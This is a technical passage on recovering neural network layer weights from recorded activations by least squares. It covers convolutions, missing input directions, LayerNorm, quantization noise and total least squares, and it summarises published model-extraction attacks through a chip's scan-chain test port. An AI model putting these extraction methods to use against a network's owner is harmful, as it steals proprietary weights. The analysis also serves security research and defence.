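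The system could not restore the later convolutions of either network after this much damage. Most of them had too few positions, such as 64 positions for 1,152 weights per filter. More inputs would fix this, but the system would have to store the extra outputs. Instead, it locates the damaged weights and solves only for those, treating the rest as known. An observer who can record more images doesn't face the storage problem, and one who already knows some of the weights can solve for only the others.

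The digit network's second convolution is more puzzling, because it had 576 positions for 288 weights. One possible reason is that the system ignores ReLU, both when it prepares its stored data and when it repairs a layer. Each patch entering the second convolution would then be a linear function of a 5-by-5 window of the original one-channel image, plus a constant. The 576 patches would therefore span at most 26 dimensions, far short of the 288 needed. This limit doesn't apply to an observer who records the network's activations with ReLU applied.

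### Stride, groups and batch normalization

The stride is the number of positions the window moves at each step. With a stride of 2, the 56-by-56 layer produces a 28-by-28 output, so one image gives 784 equations. This still exceeds the 577 unknowns, but by a much smaller margin. The observer keeps only the patches that the layer uses.

In a grouped convolution, each output channel depends only on the input channels in its own group. With four groups, the 64-channel layer has 145 unknowns per output channel. A depthwise convolution, which MobileNets use, has one input channel per group, so each output channel has only ten unknowns. The observer solves each group separately, using a patch matrix built from that group's input channels. If the grouping is unknown, the observer can solve for all 577 unknowns, and with varied enough data the weights outside each group will be zero.

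Batch normalization after the convolution merges into the weights and bias, as it does in a fully connected layer, because it applies the same scale and shift at every position within an output channel. If it multiplied the output of the one-dimensional example by 3 and added 2, the observer would recover the kernel (6, −3) and the bias 5.

Normalization before the convolution also merges into it, except at the edge of the image. The layer adds its border of zeros after the normalization, so the normalization's shift doesn't apply there, and windows that overlap the border effectively have a different bias. The observer can drop the outermost ring of outputs and still have 2,916 equations in the 56-by-56 case.

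### When the kernel size, stride and padding are unknown

Kernel size, stride and padding determine which patches the layer uses, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2018) explains. An observer who doesn't know them can try each plausible combination, build the patches and solve for the weights. The right combination fits the outputs to within rounding error, while a wrong one usually leaves larger errors that no choice of weights can remove.

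The size of the output rules out most combinations in advance:

output width = (input width − kernel width + 2 × padding) / stride + 1, rounded down

If a 56-by-56 input gives a 56-by-56 output, the stride is almost certainly 1 and the padding follows from the kernel size. If the true kernel is 3-by-3 with 64 input channels, the likely candidate kernel sizes behave as follows on one sufficiently varied image.

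| Kernel tried | Padding | Unknowns per output channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-by-1 | 0 | 65 | Errors remain |
| 3-by-3 | 1 | 577 | Exact fit |
| 5-by-5 | 2 | 1,601 | Exact fit, with a ring of zeros around the true weights |
| 7-by-7 | 3 | 3,137 | Exact fit to almost any outputs, right or wrong |

A larger kernel can always match a smaller one if its outer weights are zero, so the observer should choose the smallest kernel that fits. The 7-by-7 kernel has one more unknown than the image has equations, so its fit should be checked on a second image.

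Some layers pad with repeated or reflected pixels instead of zeros. The observer can first fit the interior outputs, whose windows don't touch the border, and then check which kind of padding reproduces the outputs at the edge. Padding can also help recovery. If the layer in the one-dimensional example added a zero at each end of the ramp, the last patch would be (4, 0). That patch lies off the line, so the ramp would determine the kernel.

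### What pooling removes

Many image networks apply a convolution and then pooling, which shrinks each channel by replacing each small block of outputs with one number. If the observer can read activations only after pooling, the effect on recovery depends on how the network computes that number.

Average pooling keeps the problem linear. With 2-by-2 blocks, the average of four outputs equals the kernel applied to the average of their four patches, plus the bias, so the observer averages the patches and solves as before. The 56-by-56 layer still gives 784 equations per image. Natural images already have little fine detail, and averaging the patches weakens it further. In networks that average a whole channel into one number, the observer gets one equation per image and needs at least 577 images.

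Max pooling keeps the largest output in each block but not its position. In the one-dimensional example, pooling the first two outputs, 0 and 5, gives 5. The observer can't tell whether (1, 3) or (3, 2) produced it, so doesn't know which equation to write. The other outputs in the block supply only inequalities. Where the image is smooth, the patches in a block are nearly identical, so a wrong guess causes little error, but those patches also add little information. Chen and Fan's attack avoids this problem because the client can push every competing value far below the one it is reading.

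## When the observed activations do not span the input space

Recorded inputs often do not span a layer's input space. The augmented input matrix X then has rank below d + 1, and many weight settings reproduce every recorded output exactly. The observer can still describe all the settings that fit and identify the new inputs for which they all give the same output.

### All the weights that fit

Suppose XN = 0 for some matrix N. Then X(A + N) = XA = Y, so the weights and biases in A + N fit the recordings as well as those in A. Conversely, if two settings both fit, their difference N satisfies XN = 0. Adding every such N to any one solution therefore gives the full solution set.

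Each column of N changes one neuron's weights and bias, and it can be any vector that X maps to zero. If X has rank r, these vectors form a space of d + 1 − r dimensions, so the solution for a layer with m neurons has m(d + 1 − r) free parameters.

If the observer records the two-input layer from earlier, with W = [[2, −1], [0.5, 3]] and b = (1, −2), on the inputs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), then X has rank 2 instead of 3 and sends (1, −1, 1) to zero. The first neuron could therefore have weights (2 + t, −1 − t) and bias 1 + t for any number t. These inputs are the ramp's patches from the convolution example, and the first neuron has the same weights and bias as that kernel. The weights (1, 0) with bias 0, which also fitted the ramp, are the case t = −1. For the input (1, 0), they give 1, whereas the real neuron gives 3.

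The recordings still determine some combinations of the parameters. For every t, the two weights add up to 1, and the second weight and the bias add up to 0. The recordings also determine the output for some new inputs. If a new augmented input is a linear combination of the rows of X, its output is the same combination of the recorded outputs. For example, the input (10, 11) is far from the recorded inputs but lies on the same line, so every solution gives an output of 10.

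*AlphaEdit* (2024), a method for changing facts stored in a language model, uses this freedom. It allows only weight changes that send a collection of recorded activations to zero, which in theory leaves the layer's outputs for those activations unchanged.

### The minimum-norm solution

The pseudoinverse picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For the first neuron, that sum is

(2 + t)² + (−1 − t)² + (1 + t)²

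Its derivative is 6t + 8, which is zero at t = −4/3. The minimum-norm solution therefore has weights (2/3, 1/3) and bias −1/3. Its sum of squares is 2/3, compared with 6 for the true parameters. For the input (1, 0) it gives 1/3, which is further from the correct 3 than the output of the solution with t = −1.

We can get the same answer by splitting the true parameters, (2, −1, 1), into two perpendicular parts. The first is a combination of the rows of X, and the second is a multiple of (1, −1, 1), which X sends to zero. The recordings determine the first part and contain no information about the second. The minimum-norm solution keeps the first part and sets the second to zero.

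Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares is a convention, and the result depends on whether that sum includes the bias. Some regression software subtracts the average from every column before solving, which leaves the bias out. The minimum then moves to t = −3/2, giving weights (0.5, 0.5) and bias −0.5. Two observers with the same recordings and correct software can therefore report different weights.

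### Where the missing directions come from

The simplest cause is too few recordings, since n pairs can't give a rank above n. The data can also limit the rank. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are nearly always black, so their columns in X are zero. The recordings then contain no information about the weights on those pixels, although the observer can still recover the others.

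A ReLU neuron that never fires has the same effect on the layer after it. Sigmoid neurons cause a related problem because the sigmoid function maps strongly negative inputs to almost exactly 0 and strongly positive inputs to almost exactly 1. The observer can't recover the outgoing weights of a neuron stuck at 0. A neuron stuck at 1 duplicates the column of ones, so the observer can recover only the sum of each outgoing weight and the bias of the neuron it feeds into.

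A bottleneck earlier in the network can remove many directions. If a linear layer expands 16 numbers into 64 with no nonlinearity afterwards, the 64 numbers vary in only 16 dimensions. A ReLU after the expansion bends this 16-dimensional set, and enough samples can then span all 64 dimensions. George and Saab (2026), in *Generalization behavior of OPTQ and the role of regularization*, use this arrangement as a simple model of what one network layer passes to the next. The ReLU helps only if neurons switch on and off across the recordings, because the layer behaves linearly and the bottleneck remains as long as the same neurons stay on.

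### LayerNorm's missing dimension

LayerNorm, the normalization in GPT-2 and many other transformers, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which removes one dimension from the next layer's inputs. It then divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each entry j by a learned scale gⱼ, and adds a learned shift cⱼ.

Call the vector after the division z. Its entries add up to zero, or equivalently, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) puts it, z is orthogonal to the vector of all ones. The next linear layer receives u, where uⱼ = gⱼzⱼ + cⱼ. If none of the scales is zero, zⱼ = (uⱼ − cⱼ)/gⱼ, and setting the sum of these to zero gives

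u₁/g₁ + … + u_d/g_d = c₁/g₁ + … + c_d/g_d

The right-hand side, which we call κ, is the same for every input, so all the inputs lie on one hyperplane. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes how the learned scale stretches and tilts this hyperplane. Because every input lies on it, X maps the vector (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d, −κ) to zero. For any number s, adding s/gⱼ to a neuron's jth weight, for every j, and subtracting sκ from its bias therefore leaves all its outputs unchanged.

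Suppose the scales are (1, 2, 4) and the shifts are (1, 0, 2), so κ = 1.5. A neuron with weights (3, 1, 2) and bias 0 then gives the same output as one with weights (5, 2, 2.5) and bias −3 for any text fed into the model, so the observer cannot distinguish them. If κ is zero, for example because there is no shift, the observer can recover the bias, but each neuron's weights still have one degree of freedom.

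Dividing by the standard deviation puts the vectors on a sphere inside the hyperplane. When the vectors have three or more entries, points on that sphere are enough to span the hyperplane, so the division doesn't remove another dimension and the rank of X can reach d.

If the observer records the vector before LayerNorm instead, the merged bias Wc + b is unique, but the merged weights are not, because adding the same constant to all of a neuron's merged weights leaves its output unchanged.

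RMSNorm, which Llama models use, avoids the problem because it skips the centring step, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) explains. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's final activations have 768 entries but effectively span only 757 dimensions, and LayerNorm can't account for all 11 missing dimensions.

### Reading a network through a chip's test port

A scan chain links a chip's registers, which hold numbers between steps of a calculation, so that engineers can shift the contents out through a debug port and look for faults. Potluri and Aysu (2021), in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, showed that these contents can reveal a network's weights. Their attacker works for an outside company that assembles and tests chips. He or she runs the network for a set number of clock cycles, switches the chip to debug mode and reads the activations. The attacker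 can't read the weights through the port and doesn't use it to write values into the chip.

One attack on ReLU networks finds an input at which a chosen neuron is active, changes one input value slightly, and divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in that value. In the first layer, this ratio is the neuron's weight on that input.

In the second layer, the attack runs into rank deficiency. Changing one pixel affects every firing neuron in the first layer, so it gives only one equation for all of a second-layer neuron's weights. Changing each pixel slightly in turn gives at most one independent equation per pixel, which is too few if the first layer has more neurons than the input has pixels. Potluri and Aysu therefore used a constraint solver to find inputs that switch on one first-layer neuron at a time. On a digit-recognition network with 25,120 parameters, the attack took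 about 15,000 queries, and the largest error in any parameter was around 10⁻¹⁶.

*Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Jiang, Potluri and Ho, 2023) replaced the small changes with random images and least squares. Its attacker also works at a test facility, knows the number and width of the layers and the activation function, and reads the full output of every hidden layer. The networks use sigmoids, which the attacker can invert, and the same set of queries is used for every layer.

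The attack was tested on 14 networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For 11 of them, it took 785 queries, one for each pixel and one for the bias. The other three had hidden layers with 1,024, 1,408 and 2,048 neurons, and each took one more query than its hidden layer had neurons.

In the two networks with reported ranks, some of the deeper layers had more than one solution. Most neurons there gave outputs extremely close to 0 or 1, so the recorded activations varied too little. The table lists these layers. A network labeled 784-256-64-32-10 has 784 inputs, three hidden layers and ten outputs. The last column is the missing rank multiplied by the number of neurons.

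| Network | Layer | Unknowns per neuron | Rank | Free numbers in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-256-64-32-10 | Third | 65 | 46 | 608 of 2,080 |
| 784-256-64-32-10 | Fourth | 33 | 31 | 20 of 330 |
| 784-256-128-64-32-10 | Third | 129 | 107 | 1,408 of 8,256 |

In the second network, the fourth and fifth layers had full rank even though the third did not, because the nonlinearity increased the rank of the activations.

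Jiang and colleagues used the minimum-norm solution for these layers, and both copies classified the test digits as accurately as the originals, at 97.21% and 97.3%. Across all 14 networks, 12 copies matched the original accuracy. The other two lost 0.96 and 0.11 percentage points. The recordings came from random images and the test used real digits, so the copies were accurate on inputs the attacker had not recorded. But a copy can match the original's accuracy and still classify some images differently, and Jiang and colleagues say their method does not guarantee agreement on arbitrary inputs.

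If a neuron stayed near 0 in the recordings, almost any outgoing weight fits them. Small weights are preferable because a large one would cause serious errors in the copy if the neuron fired later. The minimum-norm solution gives the neuron a weight near zero, so it has little effect on the copy's output.

The copies also worked fairly well with too few queries to determine the first layer. With 550 queries, most of the networks examined reached about 90% accuracy (90.22% in one example), even though that many queries leaves at least 235 degrees of freedom per neuron in the first layer. For random inputs, the minimum-norm solution keeps roughly 550/785, or 70%, of the sum of squares of each neuron's true parameters, which is evidently enough to tell ten digits apart.

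The new attack took 785 queries on the 784-256-64-32-10 network, compared with 471,882 for the 2021 attack. The reported accuracy gain, 32% on average, is less convincing because it comes mostly from networks where the older attack's constraint solver failed, sometimes for a whole layer. Jiang and colleagues used a solver from SciPy, a free Python library, while Potluri and Aysu had used IBM's CPLEX, so a stronger solver might have narrowed the gap. Both studies simulated the hardware, so neither shows how well the attack works on a physical chip.

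### How many directions transformer activations cover

Published measurements for language models seem to disagree widely. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of 10 million vectors for each kind of activation they studied. Effective rank equals k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and is lower when a few dominate. It was about 90% of the full width for the residual stream, the running total that carries activations from one transformer block to the next, and about 60% for the outputs of the attention mechanism.

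The residual stream matters more for recovery than the attention outputs because, after normalization, it is the input to the attention projections and the feed-forward layers. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, all the residual stream's singular values were above 1% of the largest. A linear layer produces the attention outputs, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the outputs' low rank to that layer's weights. An observer can still recover a layer with low-rank outputs if its inputs are varied enough.

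Other studies report far lower numbers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives effective ranks of 57 and 59 out of 4,096 at two depths of a Llama model. It counted singular values above a fixed cutoff and used only 200 prompts, so the count could not have exceeded 200 if each prompt supplied one vector. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found only a few dozen directions above *AlphaEdit*'s cutoff in the inputs to a feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B.

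A low count often means that a few directions are very strong, while the others may be weak but still present. *GPTQ-intrinsic LoRA* (2026) found that a single singular value dominates the inputs to one feed-forward layer in two small Qwen3 models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) links this concentration to a few very large activation values, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If the cutoff is set relative to the strongest direction, one such direction can leave all the others below it. Wang and colleagues left out vectors of extreme length, which is probably part of why their figures are higher.

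Liu, Liu and Li (2026) show in *BetaEdit* that treating weak directions as missing can cause errors. They note that the matrix of recorded activations typically has full rank, so *AlphaEdit* has to round small singular values down to zero to find directions in which it can change the weights. Its edits therefore alter the outputs they were supposed to preserve. In tests on Llama-3-8B, this error grew over 2,000 edits. An observer with exact recordings can still use weak directions to determine the weights, though noise makes this much harder.

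### Covering the missing directions

More data helps only if it contains new directions. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives an example from models that pass activations through the same block many times. In Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, one layer takes inputs with 10,560 entries. On the first pass, only 43 directions carried more than a thousandth of the strongest direction's energy (its squared singular value). When Li increased the number of prompts from 50 to 1,000, the count fell to 20. Recording the same words on later passes was far more useful, raising the count to 259 on the second pass and 363 on the fifth.

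An observer who chooses the network's inputs can also keep its neurons away from saturation. Jiang and colleagues drew pixel values from a narrow range near zero, such as 0 to 1/5, so that the early sigmoids stayed responsive and the deeper layers were more likely to have full rank. A defence that rounds pixels to very few grey levels would turn all these values into zero, so the observer would have to use the full range and would get a less accurate copy.

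Injecting activations directly into the layer is more reliable. The observer needs only one extra input for each missing dimension. In the two-input example, feeding in (1, 0) and reading 3 from the first neuron gives 3 + 2t = 3, so t = 0. Injection also solves the LayerNorm problem, but only if the observer can inject after the normalization, because LayerNorm centres anything injected earlier.

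The test port in these studies only reads values, so an attacker can't use it to feed the missing activations to the layer. In a network split between a GPU and a TEE, the device's owner could in principle change what the GPU sends to the shielded layer, but Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who follows the protocol. An attacker who controls only the network's own input has to search for inputs that produce the missing activations, as Potluri and Aysu did. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, that search failed more often as networks got deeper.

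### Damping and public weights

Missing directions also cause a problem when compressing language models. GPTQ, also known as OPTQ, rounds a layer's weights to a few bits, one column at a time. After each step, it adjusts the remaining weights to keep the outputs on sample text nearly unchanged. This adjustment requires the inverse of XᵀX, which may not exist, so GPTQ adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) notes that this step, called damping, gives the matrix full rank.

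The usual λ is 1% of the average diagonal entry. vLLM's *gptq_quantize* uses this default and separately handles inputs that were always zero. If the inversion still fails, it rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value without any adjustment. In tests on synthetic data, George and Saab found that the 1% rule worked well with many samples but could lead to large errors with few. Choosing λ based on the number of samples avoided most of those errors.

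An observer can add the same term and compute (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. This makes the calculation possible but doesn't recover the missing part of the weights, because the answer approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ shrinks. Damping works better in compression because GPTQ starts from the original weights, and damping keeps the rounded weights close to them. In recovery, it pulls the unknown weights towards zero.

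A public model can give the observer a better starting point than zero. Many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and Zhou and colleagues assume that an attacker can identify the public model. If A₀ holds the public weights and biases, the observer can solve for the smallest change that fits:

A = A₀ + X⁺(Y − XA₀)

This formula gives the private weights in directions that the recordings cover and keeps the public weights in the others. Suppose the first neuron in the example came from a public neuron with weights (1.8, −0.9) and bias 1. The formula then gives weights (1.9, −0.9) and bias 0.9. For the input (1, 0), the recovered neuron outputs 2.8, which is much closer to the true output of 3 than the 1/3 from the ordinary minimum-norm solution.

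Fine-tuning probably changes the weights little in directions that the recordings miss. As *AGZO* (2026) explains, each gradient step changes a linear layer's weights only within the span of its input activations. If the recordings cover every direction that appeared during fine-tuning, and training used plain gradient steps, the formula recovers the weights exactly. Common training methods can also change the weights somewhat outside that span, because Adam rescales the update to each weight separately and weight decay shrinks the weights in every direction, including unused ones.

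Evidence from real models is encouraging but indirect. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* used public weights to undo the scrambling of private ones. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched at least 99.92% of the scrambled weight vectors to their public counterparts. The rebuilt classifiers made the same predictions as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. This suggests that fine-tuned weights stay close to the public ones, but the attack used scrambled weights rather than activation pairs.

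Knowing that the change has low rank also helps, but only partly. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, adds a product BC to W, where B has k columns, C has k rows, and k is small. If the observer can determine the space spanned by B's columns from the recorded outputs, each missing input direction leaves k free numbers instead of m, which is 256 times fewer when m = 4,096 and k = 16. But the change has the same low rank whatever values C takes along the missing directions, so the observer must also assume that the change is small, or record some new inputs, to choose among those values.

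### When agreement on seen data is enough

For any new input, the observer can calculate the part of the augmented vector that is perpendicular to every row of X. If that part is zero, all the solutions give the same output. Otherwise, the minimum-norm solution's output is wrong by the dot product of that part and the neuron's true parameters. For the input (1, 0), the perpendicular part is (2/3, −2/3, 2/3) and the true parameters are (2, −1, 1), so the error is 8/3. The observer can't calculate this error without knowing the true parameters, but can use the size of the perpendicular part to identify inputs where the error could be large.

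A copy that matches the original layer on the observed activations will match it on all inputs to the network if the earlier layers stay the same and can never produce the missing directions. For example, LayerNorm centres everything that reaches the next layer, and a narrow linear layer limits the directions its outputs can span. If a direction is missing only because a neuron was silent, the copy may differ from the original when a new input makes that neuron fire.

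If the sample lacks directions that the layer's other inputs use, the copy can fail in ordinary use. In Li's compression tests, calibrating GPTQ on only the first pass through the repeated block gave worse results than simple rounding on five of nine models, because later passes used directions that the first pass barely used. Calibrating on all the passes gave better results than either method on all nine. Held-out recordings from the first pass would probably not have revealed the problem, so an observer should test a recovered layer on other kinds of text and on later stages of the computation.

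How much this matters also depends on what the observer wants to do with the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trained matrices to translate GPT-2 Small's intermediate activations into predictions. At the final layer, a matrix trained at rank 64 had an error within 7% of the full-rank matrix's, while truncating the full-rank matrix to rank 64 raised its error by 54%. The two trained matrices therefore differed substantially but predicted about equally well. Someone who only wants to run the model could use either, but anyone who fine-tunes the earlier layers of a copied network needs to know which directions the observed activations missed, because further training can move activations into those directions.

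## Noise, rounding and the accuracy of the recovered weights

Recorded activations contain small errors, mostly because networks compute in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Errors in the outputs average out over many activation pairs, but slowly in directions where the inputs barely vary. Errors in the inputs can bias the recovered weights, and more data doesn't remove that bias.

### The error along each direction

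With errors in the outputs, the recordings satisfy Y = XA + E instead of Y = XA. Least squares then gives

(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY = A + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE

The last term is the error in the recovered parameters. Suppose the entries of E are independent, average zero and all have standard deviation σ. The error in the parameters then also averages zero, and for each neuron its covariance matrix is

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ · σ²I · X(XᵀX)⁻¹ = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

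If X stretches a direction by its singular value s, XᵀX stretches it by s². The variance of the error along that direction is therefore σ²/s², and the standard deviation is σ/s.

If the inputs average zero along a direction and have standard deviation τ there, s is about τ√n. With σ = 0.001 and 10,000 pairs, s is 100 and the typical error is 0.00001 where the inputs have standard deviation 1. Where they have standard deviation 0.001, s is 0.1 and the typical error is 0.01. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves both errors, so the observer would need 10 billion pairs to reduce the second error to 0.00001.

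The condition number of X is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, which is 1,000 here. It limits how much larger the relative error in the weights can be than the relative error in the outputs. Forming XᵀX squares the condition number, which can increase rounding error. Double precision carries about 16 digits, so if X has a condition number of 10⁸, solving with XᵀX may leave no correct digits in the weakest direction, while factorizing X directly leaves about eight.

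### Good predictions from inaccurate weights

A large error in the weights can produce a tiny error in the outputs. Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 3), its two inputs are almost always nearly equal, and the observer recovers (2.5, 2.5). For the input (1, 1.001), the neuron gives 5.003 and a copy with the recovered weights gives 5.0025. But for the input (1, 0), the neuron gives 2 and the copy gives 2.5.

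The weight error along a direction is about σ/(τ√n), and a typical input multiplies it by τ, so each direction, weak or strong, contributes about σ/√n to the prediction error. Over all d + 1 directions, the squared prediction error on the recorded inputs averages σ²(d + 1)/n, whatever the singular values are. Testing the copy on more data of the same kind therefore won't reveal which weights are wrong.

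In their test-port attack, Jiang and colleagues compared one recovered neuron with the original on 10,000 test digits. Most of the output errors were below 10⁻⁹, even though the neuron was in a third layer whose weights the data did not fully determine. They measured these errors after the sigmoid, which flattens large values, so part of the agreement probably comes from saturation.

The observer can still estimate how large the weight errors are without knowing the true weights. Dividing the sum of a neuron's squared residuals by n − d − 1 gives an estimate of σ². Combining this with X, which is known, gives an estimate of the full covariance matrix of the errors.

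### Rounding in 16-bit and 8-bit networks

Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step Δ causes an error between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If all errors in that range are equally likely, their variance is Δ²/12, so the standard deviation is about 0.29Δ. Floating-point numbers have larger steps at larger sizes. For outputs between 1 and 2, the common formats give:

| Format | Step | Standard deviation of the error |
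|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0.00000012 | 0.00000003 |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 0.00098 | 0.00028 |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 0.0078 | 0.0023 |
| FP8 E4M3 (8 bits) | 0.125 | 0.036 |

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, examined the instructions that GPUs run for language models. The matrix multiplications read 16-bit inputs but add up the products in 32-bit precision. Most of the error comes at the end, when the GPU rounds the result to 16 bits for storage. GPUs round to nearest, so these errors average about zero, which suits least squares. An observer who records the stored 16-bit inputs has the exact numbers that the layer multiplied, so only the outputs contain errors.

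In 32-bit networks, the additions are the main source of error. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, the error in a sum of k + 1 numbers is at most about ku times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 numbers in FP32, that factor is 0.00024. Because the errors partly cancel, *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of about 4u√k, which holds with at least 99.93% probability and reduces the factor to 0.000015. In its tests of three networks on four kinds of GPU, the results of individual operations typically differed between GPUs by 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. For transformers, these differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

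Many deployed models also quantize their weights and activations, rounding them to 8 or 4 bits. With b-bit integers, the step between adjacent values is the range divided by 2ᵇ − 1, so each extra bit roughly halves the noise. Federici, van Breugel and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Quantization Error*, used this step size to derive a formula for the noise in a quantized linear layer. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, the formula was accurate for most layers at signal-to-noise ratios between 5 and 50 decibels, where the noise is about 56% to 0.3% of the output's size.

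Those measurements compare the quantized layer with the original one, so they overstate the noise for someone who wants the deployed weights. Least squares recovers the rounded weights that the layer actually uses. It cannot recover the digits of the original weights that were lost in rounding, because they have no effect on the recordings.

The number of bits also affects noise in floating-point formats. *KBBQ* (2026) reports that, across 3,968 measurements, noise was a median of 13.24 decibels lower in FP8 than in FP4. FP8's two extra bits of precision should by themselves lower noise by 12.04 decibels, to a quarter of its amplitude. The remaining difference may come from how the two formats share scales among numbers.

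An owner can also add noise deliberately. If the noise is independent on each run, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.1 means the observer needs 10,000 times as many pairs for the same accuracy, but it also disturbs the network's answers. Adding noise to a language model's logits has the same tradeoff. A secret mask can be much larger because the owner removes its effect afterwards.

### When the Δ²/12 rule fails

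The rule holds only if the values vary across many rounding steps and stay within the format's range. The hardware replaces any value outside the range with the largest allowed number, which is called clipping. The resulting error can be much larger than half a step, and it doesn't average out because it always has the same sign for large positive values. Federici and colleagues assume that clipping is rare.

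When values vary by less than one rounding step, rounding can remove all information about the weight. For example, if every input lies between 0 and 0.4 and the step is 1, they all round to zero, and the error is the input with its sign reversed.

Floating-point outputs also break the assumption that every equation has the same σ. A BF16 output near 1 has a step of 0.0078, but one near 100 has a step of 0.5. The observer can correct for this by dividing each equation by its own step before solving, which gives the more accurate equations more influence. This takes more computation, because each neuron then needs its own matrix, as with ReLU outputs.

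### Transformer activations and their outliers

How much these errors affect the weights depends on how widely the inputs vary. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it takes 2,051 of 4,096 perpendicular directions to account for 90% of the variance in the activations. The other half share the remaining 10%, so their standard deviation is still about a third of the stronger half's, on average.

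In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, by contrast, one direction holds at least 90% of the variance. The usual cause, described in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), is a few coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical activation, concentrated at a single token position and nearly constant across inputs. Outliers often grow with depth. In a fine-tuned transformer tested by *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026), the top 1% accounted for 15% of the activations' sum of squares at the start and 55% by layer 11.

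A huge outlier raises the condition number, but that alone doesn't make the other weights less accurate. The error along each direction depends on that direction's singular value, and the outlier doesn't change the other singular values.

Rounding changes this because the outlier can set the step size for every other entry. If an activation vector contains a value of 8,000, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the hardware stores it in 8-bit integers covering −8,000 to 8,000, the step is about 63, so entries around 1 become zero. FP8 represents small entries more accurately. If 8,000 maps to 448, the largest E4M3 value, an entry of 1 has an error of at most about 6%. Outliers still reduce accuracy in both integer and floating-point formats, according to the formulas in *INT v.s. FP* (2025). Using a separate scale for each smaller group of numbers usually helps.

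The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calculates a separate activation scale for each token. If the outliers occur at only one token, only that token's activations are rounded coarsely, and the observer can discard its activation pair. Future models may have fewer outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* mentions a 1.4-billion-parameter model that researchers trained without the usual outliers by changing the optimizer.

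### Errors in the recorded inputs

Suppose the layer receives x, but the observer records x + δ, where δ is random, independent of x, and has standard deviation η in every entry. For a single weight w and inputs that average zero, least squares divides the covariance of the recorded input and the output by the variance of the recorded input. The covariance is still wτ², because δ has no effect on the output. The variance has grown to τ² + η². With many pairs, the observer therefore gets

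w · τ²/(τ² + η²)

The same factor applies along each direction in a layer with many inputs. If η = 0.1, the recovered weights are 1% too small along a direction where the inputs have standard deviation 1, half their true size where it is 0.1, and almost zero where it is 0.01. Collecting more pairs does not correct this error, because the estimate converges to these shrunken weights.

The bias arises only when the observer's inputs are less exact than the layer's. If the layer rounds its inputs before multiplying and the observer records the unrounded values, the layer computes w·(x + δ) + b, where δ is the rounding error, so rounding adds w·δ to the output. If the rounding step Δ is small enough that δ is uncorrelated with x, this term is ordinary output noise with variance Δ²/12 times the sum of the squared weights, and it averages out.

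This difference matters to someone who computes the inputs of a private final layer by running a public model, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did with BERT. For Llama-3.1-8B, Zhu and colleagues compared the vector entering the final projection with a 32-bit reference. The mean squared error was 0.0019 in BF16, a root-mean-square error of about 0.044 per entry, and only 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in FP32. If an observer recomputes the vector in BF16, the recovered weights could therefore shrink by about half along directions where the vector's standard deviation is 0.044. Using FP32 should avoid most of this bias even if the service runs in BF16, because the service's rounding errors then act mainly as output noise.

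Total least squares is the standard correction when the recorded inputs are inexact. Ordinary least squares changes only Y to make the equations consistent. Total least squares finds the smallest combined change to X and Y. For one output y and no bias, the usual solution is

(XᵀX − s²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where s is now the smallest singular value of X with y attached as an extra column. The subtraction removes the extra variance that the input errors added. Suppose w = 2 and the true inputs and their errors both have variance 0.01. The recorded inputs have variance 0.02 and their covariance with the output is 0.02, so ordinary least squares gives 1. Subtracting the error variance gives 0.02/(0.02 − 0.01) = 2, the true weight.

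This correction requires the errors in X and Y to have the same variance, or the observer to know the ratio of the variances and rescale the data. The column of ones for the bias is exact, so it needs separate treatment. The result is less stable than ordinary least squares, because the subtraction makes small denominators smaller. In the example, an observer who subtracts 0.011 instead of 0.01 gets 2.22. Total least squares is therefore most useful where the true inputs vary clearly more than their errors do.

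### Ridge regression and truncated singular values

Along weak directions, a biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one. Ridge regression computes (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, the same formula as the damping used in model compression. It multiplies the ordinary estimate along each direction by s²/(s² + λ), where s is the singular value for that direction, so it shrinks the estimate a lot along weak directions and very little along strong ones. Truncation treats directions with singular values below some cutoff as if they were missing from the data, setting the estimate to zero along them and leaving it unchanged along the others.

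In the earlier example of a direction with s = 0.1 and σ = 0.001, the ordinary estimate has a typical error of 0.01. If the neuron's true weights have a component of only 0.002 along that direction, the typical error is five times the size of the component. Truncation sets the component to zero, which reduces the error to 0.002, and ridge regression with λ = 0.25 does about as well. The same λ shrinks the component along a direction with s = 100 by only 0.0025%.

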